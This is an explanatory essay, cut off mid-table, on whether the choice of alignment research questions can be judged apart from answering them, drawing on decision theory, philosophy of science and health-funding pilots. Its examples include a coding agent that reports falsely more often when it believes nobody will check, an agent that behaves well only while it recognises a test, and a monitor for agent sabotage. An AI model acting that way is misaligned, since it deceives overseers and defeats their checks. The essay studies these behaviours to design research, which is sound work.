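# Can the choice of alignment research questions be assessed separately from answering them?

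## What it means to judge a research question apart from its answer

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and how to tell when a system is pursuing something else. It includes theory, experiments on existing models and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings. Much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so its results are hard to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of how well AI models judge safety research proposals, gives two examples of work that is hard to check. Work on the risks of future systems rests on forecasts, and work on detecting deception rests on attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, so neither has known correct answers to compare results against. Some proposals are also far more important than others, or much easier to make progress on, and a team that picks a poor direction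 can lose a lot of time and money before it finds out.

That first choice matters more as AI systems take over the work that follows it. AI companies now give much of this work to agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an alignment project with the same division of labour. Humans chose the problem (roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one) and wrote the scoring rules. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct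 answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. Agents that designed every experiment themselves closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Choosing questions well doesn't automatically matter more when answering them gets easier, because a poorly chosen question also wastes less effort and a laboratory could simply try more of them. But computing power and people's attention stay limited. Kanke (2026) points out in *rTaste*, a study of experiments that AI agents propose, that an agent whose experiments have predictable outcomes uses its budget badly even if it runs every one of them correctly. Anthropic argues that AI development would keep accelerating even if its models never learned to choose well, because most progress comes from scaling something up,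 seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems right for problems where failures are visible, but it is less reassuring for alignment, where a team may not notice that anything broke.

So far the laboratories appear to have kept the choice of research questions for themselves. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment of four of them by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas. Others have begun to delegate the choice, at least experimentally. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, describes an experiment on how to stop agents from duplicating one another's projects, in which about 5,300 agents had the task of finding a research direction. Anyone who plans to delegate the choice beyond experiments will want a way to assess how well agents make it.

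### Choosing and answering

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks under six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Four steps are enough for this report. A researcher chooses a question, designs a study, carries it out and interprets the results. "Answering" refers to the last three steps.

For example, a team studying flattery in chatbots chooses its question when it decides that flattery deserves the next three months more than, say, sabotage does. It designs the study by writing pairs of prompts in which the user voices a correct opinion and then a mistaken one. It carries out the study by running the prompts and counting how often the chatbot agrees. It interprets the results by working out whether the extra agreement is flattery or ordinary politeness.

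There is no sharp line between choosing a research question and designing the research. Epoch AI's "decide" phase covers what to continue as well as what to begin, so the choice recurs during a project. Research proposals also combine a question with a plan for answering it, so a reviewer may like a proposal only because of its plan.

Researchers call skill at choosing research questions "research taste", but they disagree about how much the phrase covers. The *Research Taste* entry on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, defines it as the intuition that guides people towards productive lines of inquiry. *Two rules for good research taste* describes heuristics for judging which problems are worth tackling and which papers are worth reading. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) also includes choosing which methods to try. Others apply the phrase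 to the whole course of a project. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), for example, includes designing experiments and interpreting their results.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has about the widest definition of taste. He uses the word for the intuition and good judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project, such as which problem to take up, which odd result to chase, which experiment will convince people, and which finding to build the write-up around. He defends this breadth by arguing that good judgement is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one part often helps with the rest. If so, one score could stand for all of it. But he also observes that a researcher learns within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, and may wait months or years to learn whether the problem was a good one. Because feedback on the choice of problem is so much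 slower, a researcher could spend years being good at designing experiments and poor at choosing problems.

From here on, "research taste" means skill at choosing what to work on, unless we note that a source uses the term more broadly. The distinction matters in practice because an AI system can do very well on a "taste" test in which someone else supplied the problem.

### Three meanings of "separately"

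Saying that people can assess the choice of a question separately from answering it could mean that they can judge the choice before anyone knows the answer. It could also mean that the measure of a good choice does not depend on what the answer turns out to be or on how well the work went. Or it could mean that choosing and answering are distinct skills, and someone can be good at one and poor at the other.

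Any of these can hold without the others. In Kanke's study, AI models read a recent paper, proposed five small experiments and ranked them before any had run. A separate AI system then attempted every experiment, including those ranked lowest, and three AI auditors judged the results. The rankings could be scored only after the outcomes were known.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, did nearly the opposite. They condensed published papers by the political scientist James Snyder into short proposals and paired each with a proposal by an AI model. Graders judged which proposal would teach more about American politics, assuming that nobody yet knew the answers. Snyder's answers had been in print for years, in many cases for decades, but the score did not use them. Baig and colleagues achieved both kinds of separation by asking experienced researchers to compare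 proposals that nobody had carried out.

Choosing research questions well may not be a distinct ability from answering them, even if the two can be measured separately. A test might score choices early and without reference to results, yet find that the same people score highest at both choosing and answering. Height and arm length are similar in that they can be measured separately, but tall people mostly have long arms. Choosing could also be a distinct ability even if no test could score it early or without reference to results. A head of department looking back over twenty years might still notice that one colleague kept picking fruitful problems that other people then solved.

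Hall and Myers found weak evidence that choosing research questions and designing studies are separate abilities. Graders preferred the newest models' study designs to Snyder's, but mostly did not prefer the models' questions. However, the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, so the difference could as easily come from unreliable grading as from the models lacking skill at choosing questions.

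### One question, rewritten twice

Many alignment researchers care about the question "Are models deceptive?", but nobody could settle it as it stands, partly because "deceptive" covers several kinds of behaviour. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They distinguish it from simpler kinds using several examples. A stick insect fools predators with its body shape. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player deceives strategically, bluffing because of what the opponent will come to believe. An observer could test whether the dog's deception is strategic by checking whether it gives up the trick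 once its owner is plainly sceptical.

Some difficulties in identifying deception are specific to language models. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so the model can sincerely contradict an earlier statement. Two careful readers can disagree about whether the same transcript contains deception. Forecasters would say the question is not *resolvable*, meaning it lacks a wording that would let informed people later agree on what the answer was.

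The following version of the question has an answer that people can check. Take 500 factual questions that a particular model answers correctly under a plain prompt. Does the model answer more than 30% of them falsely when told to play a dishonest salesman? Anyone with the list and the model's settings can run the test, and two people working separately would report nearly the same count. But this version loses most of what made the original question interesting. The model's intent remains as unclear as before because the model was told to play a part, and nobody will act differently on learning that the figure is 35% rather than 25%.

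The rewrite is therefore not *decision-relevant*, a term for questions where some possible answer would change what someone does. Decision-relevance depends on people's plans as well as on wording. If a company made 30% its limit for release, the salesman question would become decision-relevant even if its wording stayed the same. Something similar has happened with MASK, a benchmark of model honesty that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, uses in its risk management framework. Smith and colleagues note that it is unclear whether fictional scenarios like those in MASK produce strategic deception or role-play, so a MASK score could affect a decision without measuring the behavior that decision-makers are worried about.

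For a version with both properties, suppose that a company must decide by 1 March whether to let a coding agent's changes go live without a person reading each one. It gives the agent 400 tasks that are hard to finish honestly. In half of them the agent learns that a supervisor will compare its report with the test logs, and in the other half it learns that nobody will look. The research question is whether the share of false reports is at least five percentage points higher in the second half. The company will keep its human reviewers if it is, and let the changes through if it isn't.

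The logs show which reports were false, and the company has fixed the threshold, the date and the consequence beforehand. Like the test for the dog, the comparison varies what the agent has reason to believe about its audience to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of counterfactual comparison.

The company loses breadth, since the result covers one agent and one family of tasks. People would agree on what the answer was, but it could still mislead them. It wouldn't establish motive, because a trained reflex to the words "nobody will look" would produce the same gap as a calculated lie. An agent that recognised the test might also behave well until it was over, so a reassuring answer is weaker evidence than an alarming one. With 200 tasks in each half and a false-report rate near 10%, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage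 points, so chance could push the result across the threshold.

A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view on a larger question. For a researcher who doubts that anyone can build a dependable deception detector, the crux might be whether a detector that catches simple, reflex-like deception also catches the strategic kind. Smith and colleagues discuss the hope that it would, and argue that researchers currently lack the examples they would need to test it. So a crux may be unresolvable, at least for now. The company's question about its coding agent is resolvable and useful, but it may not be anyone's crux.

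### Reliability and predictive validity

If someone claims to tell good research questions from bad ones, one check is whether other competent people, working independently, reach the same verdicts. This agreement is called *reliability*. When Baig and colleagues first asked AI safety researchers which of two proposals was better, estimated agreement was 53%, compared with 50% by chance. It was 77% on the pairs they finally kept, after discussion and after dropping verdicts that were unsure or close.

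Agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that their judgements are right, because reviewers who all favour proposals from famous laboratories will agree with one another and may all be wrong. *Predictive validity* is how well a judgement made before the work predicts what the work achieves. Kanke's design is a simple way to measure it, because the ranking is fixed first and every experiment is then tried, even those the ranking would have ruled out. Most real decisions leave no such record, because nobody learns what the rejected projects would have found.

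Low reliability limits how well scores can predict results. In the standard theory of testing, if the scores of two comparable judges correlate at *r* and their errors are independent, a single judge's scores can't correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of *r*. If the judges correlate at 0.25, for example, the limit is 0.5. Averaging the scores of several judges raises the limit. A score that never refers to results can be reliable, but someone has to wait for results at least once to learn whether it predicts anything.

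People tend to take one of three views on how to choose research questions. Some think a question's value can be calculated in advance, as the expected gain from learning its answer before making a decision. Others think experienced researchers can recognise a good question even if they can't quantify its value. A third group doubts both views and thinks we can tell whether a question was worth choosing only from its results.

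## The view that a question's value can be calculated in advance

Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a way to score a question before anyone answers it or sees what the research leads to. The score, called the *value of information*, is how much better a decision-maker would expect to do if they could learn the answer before choosing than if they had to choose without it. When the payoffs are in money, this is the most the decision-maker should pay for the answer.

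People who favour such scores argue that anyone who chooses a question is already guessing what might be true, what people could do about it and how much that would matter. Once the guesses are written down, other people can dispute them one at a time. Supporters can hold this view without believing that the numbers are exact.

### Peirce's economy of research

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked out an early version of this view in his *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* (1879). In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) describes the note as an economic model of how scientists select projects, and suggests that it may be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

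Peirce wanted to know how to divide a fixed budget of money, time and energy among several investigations. He took the uncertainty of a result, its "probable error" *r*, and asked what a small reduction in it would be worth. Someone who knows a quantity only roughly has to do more than necessary to be on the safe side, so better knowledge saves wasted effort. He then asked what the reduction would cost. If observations are equally expensive and their errors are independent, halving the error takes four times as many of them. Dividing the worth by the cost gives what Peirce called the economic urgency of a problem:

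urgency = (*h* / *k*) × *r*⁴ / √(*a* + *r*²)

Here *h* measures how expensive the wasted effort is, *k* how expensive the investigation is, and *a* is a constant. The researcher works on the most urgent problem until its urgency falls to that of the next one, then works on both at rates that keep their urgency equal. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) equates urgency with what economists now call marginal utility, the gain from one more unit of effort.

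Doubling *h* or halving *k* doubles the urgency, but doubling *r* multiplies it by somewhere between 8 and 16. Peirce concluded that ignorance of a question matters far more than the value of its solution or the cost of finding it, and he later advised that new research money should mainly go to opening new fields. His conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that early gains in precision cost little. He was thinking of subjects like early chemistry, where William Wollaston made important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray. The first results may instead cost the most where nobody has worked out how to measure the thing of interest, as with strategic deception in AI models.

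Peirce also saw that extra precision can be useless. In *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude*, he recalls a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. The surveyor added two stretches, one measured at great expense and the other guessed by a driver. With one stretch so uncertain, there was little point in paying to measure the other so well.

### The formulas

In Peirce's model, a smaller error is always worth something. Later decision theorists started from the actions a person might take, which allows an answer to be worth nothing. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), Raiffa and Schlaifer set out to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for ordinary sampling problems. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the engineer Ronald Howard applied the approach to single uncertainties. He argued that Claude Shannon's theory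 of information could not show how much an uncertainty matters, because it covers only probabilities and not consequences.

Howard's example was a firm bidding for a contract. The firm doesn't know its own costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Learning its own costs before bidding would add 0.01 to the expected profit, while learning the rival bid would double it. Learning both is worth slightly more than the sum of the two values, so even in this simple case the value of one question depends on which others get answered.

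In the general formula, *a* stands for an action the decision-maker could take, *s* for a way the world might be, and *U*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff from taking that action in that world. E means the average over the possible worlds, weighted by how probable the decision-maker thinks each one is. The value of a perfect answer is then:

E[max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

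In the first term, the decision-maker learns *s* and picks the best action for it, and the results are averaged over everything they might learn. In the second, they must pick one action in advance and use it in every world.

Real studies give an imperfect result, *x*. The decision-maker uses it to update the probabilities and then picks the action that looks best:

E over *x* of [max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*, *s*) given *x*]] − max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

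Neither value can be negative, because the decision-maker is free to ignore what they learn. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show why with a graph of the best available payoff against the probability of one of two states. Each action is a straight line, and the best payoff follows the upper edge of the lines. A study's result changes the probability, which moves the decision-maker left or right along that edge. The study's value is the average height of the points where they might end up, minus the height where they started. If all those points lie on one straight line, the same action is best whatever the study finds, so the study has no value.

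### Deploying a monitor

Suppose a laboratory has built a monitor, a program that watches a coding agent for sabotage. The laboratory can deploy the agent under the monitor now or delay. Deploying is worth +10 if the monitor is reliable and −60 if it isn't, and delaying is worth 0 either way. The laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance the monitor is unreliable.

With no further research, deploying has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the laboratory delays and gets 0. If it could first learn whether the monitor is reliable, it would deploy in the 80% of cases where the monitor is reliable and delay in the rest. Its expected payoff would then be 0.8 × 10 = 8, so a perfect answer is worth 8.

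Suppose the best available study is right 90% of the time, whether or not the monitor is reliable. The chance of a correct reassuring result is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the chance of a false one is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the laboratory deploys only after a reassuring result, it expects 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 60 = 6, so the study is worth 6. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 60 = 0. After a reassuring result from this weaker study, there is still a one-in-seven chance that the monitor is unreliable, and at those odds deploying is no better than delaying.

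The table adds the amount of information in Shannon's sense. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

| How often the study is right | Chance the monitor is unreliable after a reassuring result | Information (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.72 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7% | 0.36 | 6 |
| 60% | 14.3% | 0.02 | 0 |

The 90% study supplies half of the information and three-quarters of the value of a perfect answer. Now suppose human reviewers would catch most of what a bad monitor missed, so that deploying is worth +10 if the monitor is reliable and +2 if it isn't. The laboratory should then deploy in either case. A perfect answer would still remove 0.72 bits of uncertainty, but it would have no value because it couldn't change what the laboratory does. A researcher who always picks the question they feel most unsure about may end up with many questions whose answers can't change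 a decision.

The example also shows that a question's value depends on the study that will answer it. Suppose the laboratory has a second question whose answer is worth only 3, but which anyone can settle by looking through some logs. A team whose monitor studies are right 90% of the time should study the monitor, for an expected gain of 6, but a team whose monitor studies are right 60% of the time should look through the logs instead.

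This limits how far the calculation separates choosing from answering. Researchers can use it to assess a choice before the answer is known, and the result doesn't depend on what the answer turns out to be. But it requires an estimate of how well they will do the work. Calculating the value of a perfect answer doesn't require that estimate, and it gives a useful upper bound, since a study that costs more than 8 can't be worthwhile here however good it is. But ranking questions by their upper bounds would still lead the weaker team to choose the wrong one.

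### What health funders tried

Health economists have applied these calculations to real funding decisions. The calculations suit health services because these services already have to decide which treatments to pay for and also fund trials that could change those decisions.

The analyst models what each treatment costs and how much it improves patients' health, converts health into money at a fixed rate, and gives every uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer then draws thousands of sets of input values from those distributions. The value of a perfect answer for one patient is the average payoff from choosing the best treatment for each set, minus the average payoff from the treatment that is best on average. Multiplying this by the number of patients the decision will affect gives an upper limit on the value of research on the whole topic. To compare questions within a topic,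 the analyst can also calculate the value of settling only one input, such as a drug's effect on survival.

Britain's National Health Service tried calculating the value of research questions in advance in a pilot for its Health Technology Assessment programme, which commissions research on treatments. Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, wanted to find out whether analysts could finish the work in time to inform the programme's priorities, and what it would cost to do this more widely. Philips, Claxton and colleagues (2006), in *Priority setting for research in health care*, worked through the case of glycoprotein IIb/IIIa antagonists, a class of drugs for a type of acute heart disease. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005), in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, did similar work for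 NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to use. They took six cases from NICE's recent appraisals, including one on clopidogrel and dipyridamole, two drugs that help prevent blood clots.

Karl Claxton and Mark Sculpher discussed both pilots in 2006 and pointed out that health services used explicit analysis to decide which treatments to adopt, but rarely to decide which research to fund. They used the results to address whether a topic needed more research, which patients a trial should include, which treatments it should compare and how long it should follow people. Much of this is study design, so in practice the method covered how to answer a question as well as which question to choose.

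The analysts meant the calculations to inform the people who set priorities, who would still make the decisions. The pilots are good evidence that analysts can produce such numbers for real funders. They are much weaker evidence that the numbers lead to better research, since testing that would require comparing the funders' choices with what they would have chosen otherwise, then waiting for the results. ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, published guidance on the method in 2020, but funders still mostly leave the ranking to panels.

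One difficulty is that the calculated value depends on how long the answer stays useful. Suppose a perfect answer is worth £10 per patient, the decision affects 50,000 patients a year, and future gains are discounted at 3.5% a year. The answer is worth about £2.3 million if it stays useful for five years and about £7.1 million if it stays useful for twenty. A £3 million trial would be worthwhile only in the second case, but nobody knows when a better drug will make the question obsolete. The calculation also assumes that doctors will act on the result, which they may not.

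Alignment researchers would find this calculation harder than health economists do. Statisticians can use the size of a drug trial to estimate roughly how far chance might distort its result. The laboratory in the monitor example can't find out whether its study is right 90% of the time without cases where it already knows whether a monitor failed. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers mostly lack such cases for deception. If they are right, the 90% would be a guess, and the value of the study depends heavily on it.

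### Whose decisions, and which options

The payoffs in the monitor example are the laboratory's. Suppose a regulator also counts harm to the public and puts the loss from deploying an unreliable monitor at 600 instead of 60. A perfect answer is still worth 8 to the regulator, but the 90% study is worth nothing, because the regulator would delay even after a reassuring result, given the remaining 2.7% risk. So the laboratory and the regulator can agree on every fact about a study and still disagree on whether it is worth doing.

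The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that this problem is general, because any ranking of scientific questions by significance depends on what people want, whether for practical reasons or out of curiosity. He proposed that the research agenda be the one representatives of different groups would settle on after learning about one another's needs and what the sciences could offer.

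A defender of the calculation can reply that it at least shows where people disagree. The laboratory and the regulator differ over one number, which they can debate without also debating the study's accuracy. This seems right, but Kitcher's main point stands, because the calculation can begin only once someone has decided whose losses count. The calculation also gives no value to a question that interests people but affects no decision. Peirce partly answered this in *§23. Economy of Research*, where he valued knowledge that leads to other knowledge by the trouble it saves in reaching it. That works when researchers can already see which later question the knowledge will help answer.

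The formulas also cover only the actions that somebody has listed. Suppose an engineer thinks of deploying the agent only on tasks short enough for a person to check, which is worth 7 whether or not the monitor is reliable. The laboratory can now get 7 without any research. A perfect answer would raise that to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, so adding this one option cuts the value of a perfect answer from 8 to 2.4.

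The error can also go the other way, because research sometimes leads to an option or a whole subject that nobody had in mind. Peirce himself later wrote that the usefulness of further knowledge generally declines, but that the curve is shaped like a saw. His example was Lord Rayleigh's work on the density of nitrogen, a small refinement in measurement that led to the discovery of argon.

An analyst could add a line to the model for options that nobody has thought of yet, but its value would be a guess about how productive the research area is, and that guess could easily outweigh everything else in the sum. So the calculation suits a laboratory that must decide about a monitor next month much better than it suits someone choosing between theories of how some future kind of system might deceive people. Forecasters try to partly address this problem with conditional trees, which link a distant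 question to nearer ones whose answers would shift the forecast.

### Invented probabilities

The 20% in the example is also invented. One reply is to vary it and see how much the value changes. If the chance that the monitor is unreliable is 5%, a perfect answer is worth 3. The value rises to about 8.6 at one in seven, where the laboratory is indifferent between deploying and delaying, and falls back to 5 at 50%. So people who disagree tenfold about the probability would still put the value within a factor of three. If a rival question is worth 0.1 or 100 on any reasonable numbers, they can rank the two questions without settling their disagreement.

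When the candidates are close, though, the invented number decides the ranking. The weak study that was worth nothing when that number was 20% is worth 1.7 when it is about 14%. An applicant who wanted money for the study could lower the number by six percentage points, and few reviewers would be able to object. Honest applicants cause a milder problem, because a funder who picks the highest of many uncertain value estimates will tend to pick a study whose value was overestimated.

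People who rank questions by intuition also rely on guesses about probabilities, but those guesses are unstated, so nobody can vary them to see whether the ranking changes. This is a fair reason to write the numbers down, though it doesn't show that the calculated ranking is more accurate than an experienced researcher's. A funder might also trust a calculated score more than it deserves.

### When others work on the same question

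So far the laboratory has been the only one doing research. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher considered a community of scientists trying to find the structure of an important molecule by either of two methods. If each scientist simply picks the method more likely to succeed, they will all pick the same one. The community would usually do better if some of them worked on the less promising method, because the last few scientists to join the others add very little.

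The same holds for questions. Suppose ten teams can each work on question A, whose answer is worth 8, or on question B, whose answer is worth 6. Each team has an even chance of finding the answer, independently of the others, and a second success on the same question adds nothing. If all ten choose A, the expected total is just under 8. If they split evenly, it is about 13.6. When nine teams are already working on A, a tenth adds less than 0.01 by joining them and 3 by choosing B.

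Kitcher argued from a model that ambitious scientists may end up better distributed across questions than those who care only about the truth. If the teams that solve a question share the credit, a team that wants credit will avoid questions that many others are working on. Peirce had set such motives aside, remarking that the economics are entirely different for people who investigate to win personal distinction.

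The calculation can account for crowding by estimating what one more team would add, given what the others are doing. Peirce's own rule already compares the gain from the next unit of effort. But teams often don't know what the others are doing, and this problem may get worse as AI agents choose more of the questions, because copies of one model tend to choose the same ones. Fantl reports that when 120 agents were each free to choose an AI safety project, their choices were about as concentrated as if the agents had been divided equally among some 60 projects.

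A much larger study found a milder effect across science. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave agents sets of five related papers, asked for new ideas, and got 219,655 usable ones in 155 research areas. They measured how far apart the ideas were, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same areas, although the instructions asked for novelty. The pattern held in eleven of twelve fields, with mathematics the exception. Combining ideas from different AI models didn't close the gap. The measure compares the wording of proposals, so it can't show how many of them would have duplicated one another's results.

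More capable models may or may not produce less concentrated ideas. Of the five models that Tang and Yang tested, GPT-5.4, the only proprietary one, produced the most concentrated ideas. But Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found that models that reason before answering cover a wider range of hypotheses than models that don't. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) found that combining many people's theories improved predictions more than combining many AI models' theories, even with equal numbers of each, because the people's theories were more varied.

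Fantl's remedy is for each agent to choose its project by lottery. The agent divides its field into five to ten options, weights each by how much promising work it contains, and draws one with a real random number generator, then repeats this with narrower options until it reaches a single project. With this method, the same agents spread out as if they were choosing among about 890 projects. Agents that listed options and then took their favourite did not clearly spread out more than agents with no help, so the improvement came from the random draw.

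Fantl could not measure what agents lose when the draw sends them to a project they think is worse. In the example with ten teams, suppose each team draws A or B with odds of 8 to 6 and knows nothing about the others. The expected total is about 13.2, compared with 13.6 from a planned split and 8 if every team chooses A. For a team working alone, drawing would lower the expected gain from 4 to about 3.6.

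## The view that experienced researchers can recognise a good question

Every decision-theory formula for choosing a research question starts from a list of candidates. Somebody has to think of those candidates first, and most researchers then choose among them without calculating anything. They feel that an idea is promising or a dead end, often before they can explain why. Defenders of expert judgement think these feelings are often right.

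The simplest argument for this view is that science would barely work if researchers couldn't recognise good questions. There are far more possible experiments than anyone has time for, and almost all of them would be pointless. Nobody weighs every leaf on a campus to see whether the average is an even number of milligrams. Since laboratories do keep finding things out, scientists must choose much better than chance. This is surely true, but a funder wants to know whether experts can choose between two proposals that both look sensible, and someone who is excellent at avoiding silly questions could still be poor at that.

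The careers of Nobel laureates also give the view some support. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found in *Scientific Elite* (1977) that more than half of the American laureates she studied had worked under older laureates. Many told her they had learned less about facts than about standards of work and which problems mattered. But famous scientists also attract the ablest students and can help their careers, so the pattern doesn't show how much the students gained from learning to choose problems.

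### Polanyi on seeing a problem

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of how such a skill could exist. In *Problem Solving* (Polanyi, 1957), he argued that recognising a problem that is solvable and worth solving is already a discovery. Someone who sees a problem is guessing that there is something hidden to find, and the guess can be true or false.

Polanyi compared several kinds of search. A person looking for a lost fountain pen knows exactly what they are looking for, while a person doing a crossword has only clues to a word they don't yet know. Trying to remember a forgotten name falls in between, and people often feel that the name is on the tip of their tongue shortly before they recall it. Polanyi grouped mathematical problems with the crossword, but thought mathematicians can also sense that they are getting closer to a solution. Without that sense,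 he argued, their guesses would be hopeless even if they followed the best rules.

To choose a problem, a researcher has to estimate how hard it will be, whether they are good enough to solve it, and whether the solution will be worth the talent, labour and money. A decision theorist would write down roughly these quantities. Polanyi claimed that experienced researchers can estimate them fairly reliably without writing them down, though he gave no figures. His best examples support this claim less well than they seem to. For example, he pointed out that crossword editors set puzzles of about the same difficulty every week, but the editors already know the answers.

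Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge would explain why researchers who have this skill can't write down a rule for it. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) held that no rules can account for how people find a good idea for starting an inquiry. He called this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that people have it and use it but can't fully state it. In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension*, published the same year and quoted in Joost Rekveld's *more Meno*, he tried to prove that tacit knowledge exists using a paradox from Plato's *Meno*. Looking for the solution to a problem seems absurd, because if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you don't know, you can't expect to find it. Yet people solve problems all the time. Polanyi concluded that the paradox holds only if all knowledge can be stated, and therefore that some of it can't be.

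The argument overlooks that people can often state what an answer must be like without knowing the answer. A mathematician can write down an equation without knowing its roots and recognise a root by substituting it into the equation, and none of this has to rely on tacit knowledge. Polanyi's claim is more plausible when applied to whether a question is worth pursuing, because knowing what would count as an answer doesn't settle that. The evidence for it is that good researchers disagree with one another's rules, and often with their own, while still choosing well. This is an observation about researchers, and it needs better evidence than Plato's puzzle provides.

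Polanyi's account also leaves choosing a question partly tied to answering it. Researchers can judge a problem before they solve it, but in *The Tacit Dimension* he says that a problem is good if the hunch behind it is true. So whether they chose well depends on what there was to find. He also thought that every step of solving a problem uses the same ability that lets someone see it. If he was right, people who choose well should usually answer well too.

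### From one researcher's hunch to a shared standard

A problem that suits one researcher may not suit another. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, advised scientists to choose problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for them, because a problem that is too easy wastes some of their ability and one that is too hard wastes all of it. Scientists also rely on other people's standards when they judge how important a solution would be. Polanyi listed three: plausibility, scientific value and originality. He defined scientific value as a combination of accuracy, importance to the wider theory and the interest of the subject itself. He thought that biology is less accurate than physics and narrower in scope, but makes up for this because its subject matter is interesting and that of physics is dull.

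Each scientist understands only a small part of science, so Polanyi had to explain how scientists could share these standards. He argued that each scientist can judge work in the areas next to their own. An astronomer can't assess a medical study, but a chain of scientists with overlapping expertise connects astronomy to medicine and keeps the standards of neighbouring fields roughly consistent.

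The standards conflict, because judging by plausibility favours ideas that fit current beliefs and judging by originality favours ideas that don't. Polanyi's example was a set of experiments that the fourth Lord Rayleigh published in 1947. They appeared to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could transfer up to a hundred electron volts of energy, which would have been revolutionary. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with them, but none believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating. As far as he could tell, they missed nothing by ignoring the work. The case suggests that experts can judge well before they can explain why. But it is one example, chosen by someone who knew how it had turned out, and Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good work.

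### Reasons to pursue an idea

It could make sense for a researcher to spend a year on a new method for detecting deception in AI models even if they think it has only a one-in-ten chance of working. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists need different reasons to accept an idea than to pursue it. They should accept the approach that has solved the most problems so far, but they can reasonably work on a rival that is solving problems faster. John Dalton's atomic theory attracted early nineteenth-century chemists more by its promise than by what it had achieved.

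If Laudan is right, an expert can be correct that an idea was worth pursuing even if the idea turns out to be false. This gives defenders of expert judgement a reply to critics who might think that judging a question early is just guessing its answer. But Laudan's own test, the rate of progress, relies on early results, so it can't be applied to a question that nobody has worked on yet.

Philosophers have since looked for signs of promise that are visible sooner. Rune Nyrup argued in 2015 that the fact that a hypothesis would explain a lot if it were true is mainly a reason to investigate it, not to believe it. Will Fleisher's *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022) gives other signs, such as that an idea is easy to test, suggests new experiments or comes with a useful analogy. These signs can be written down, so at least part of the skill isn't tacit.

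Jamie Shaw raised a more basic worry in *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022), drawing on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Ideas that looked hopeless have sometimes recovered when someone invented a new instrument or theory, so perhaps no test can show that an idea isn't worth pursuing. This seems like a good reason to let people work on unpopular ideas, but a weaker reason to avoid ranking ideas at all, since a laboratory with one free researcher still has to choose what she works on.

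### How researchers try to teach it

The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask the chemists he ate lunch with at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were. Later he asked which important problems they were working on, and finally why they weren't working on the ones they had named. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, he said that a problem becomes important when someone has a reasonable line of attack on it, not just because solving it would have big consequences. Time travel and antigravity would have enormous consequences, but physicists don't work on them because they have no way to start. Hamming recommended keeping ten or twenty big problems in mind and dropping everything else when an attack on one of them appears.

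His test therefore includes a judgement about how to answer the question. He also said that one of the chemists took the advice seriously and became head of his department, while he never heard of the others again. It would be hard to tell from this story whether the advice works.

Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, makes the trade-off explicit with a chart. One axis shows how feasible a problem is, for example by how long it should take, and the other shows how interesting it is, meaning how much it would add to knowledge. Suppose a student has four options:

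| Problem | Expected time | Interest (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | 3 |
| B | 12 months | 7 |
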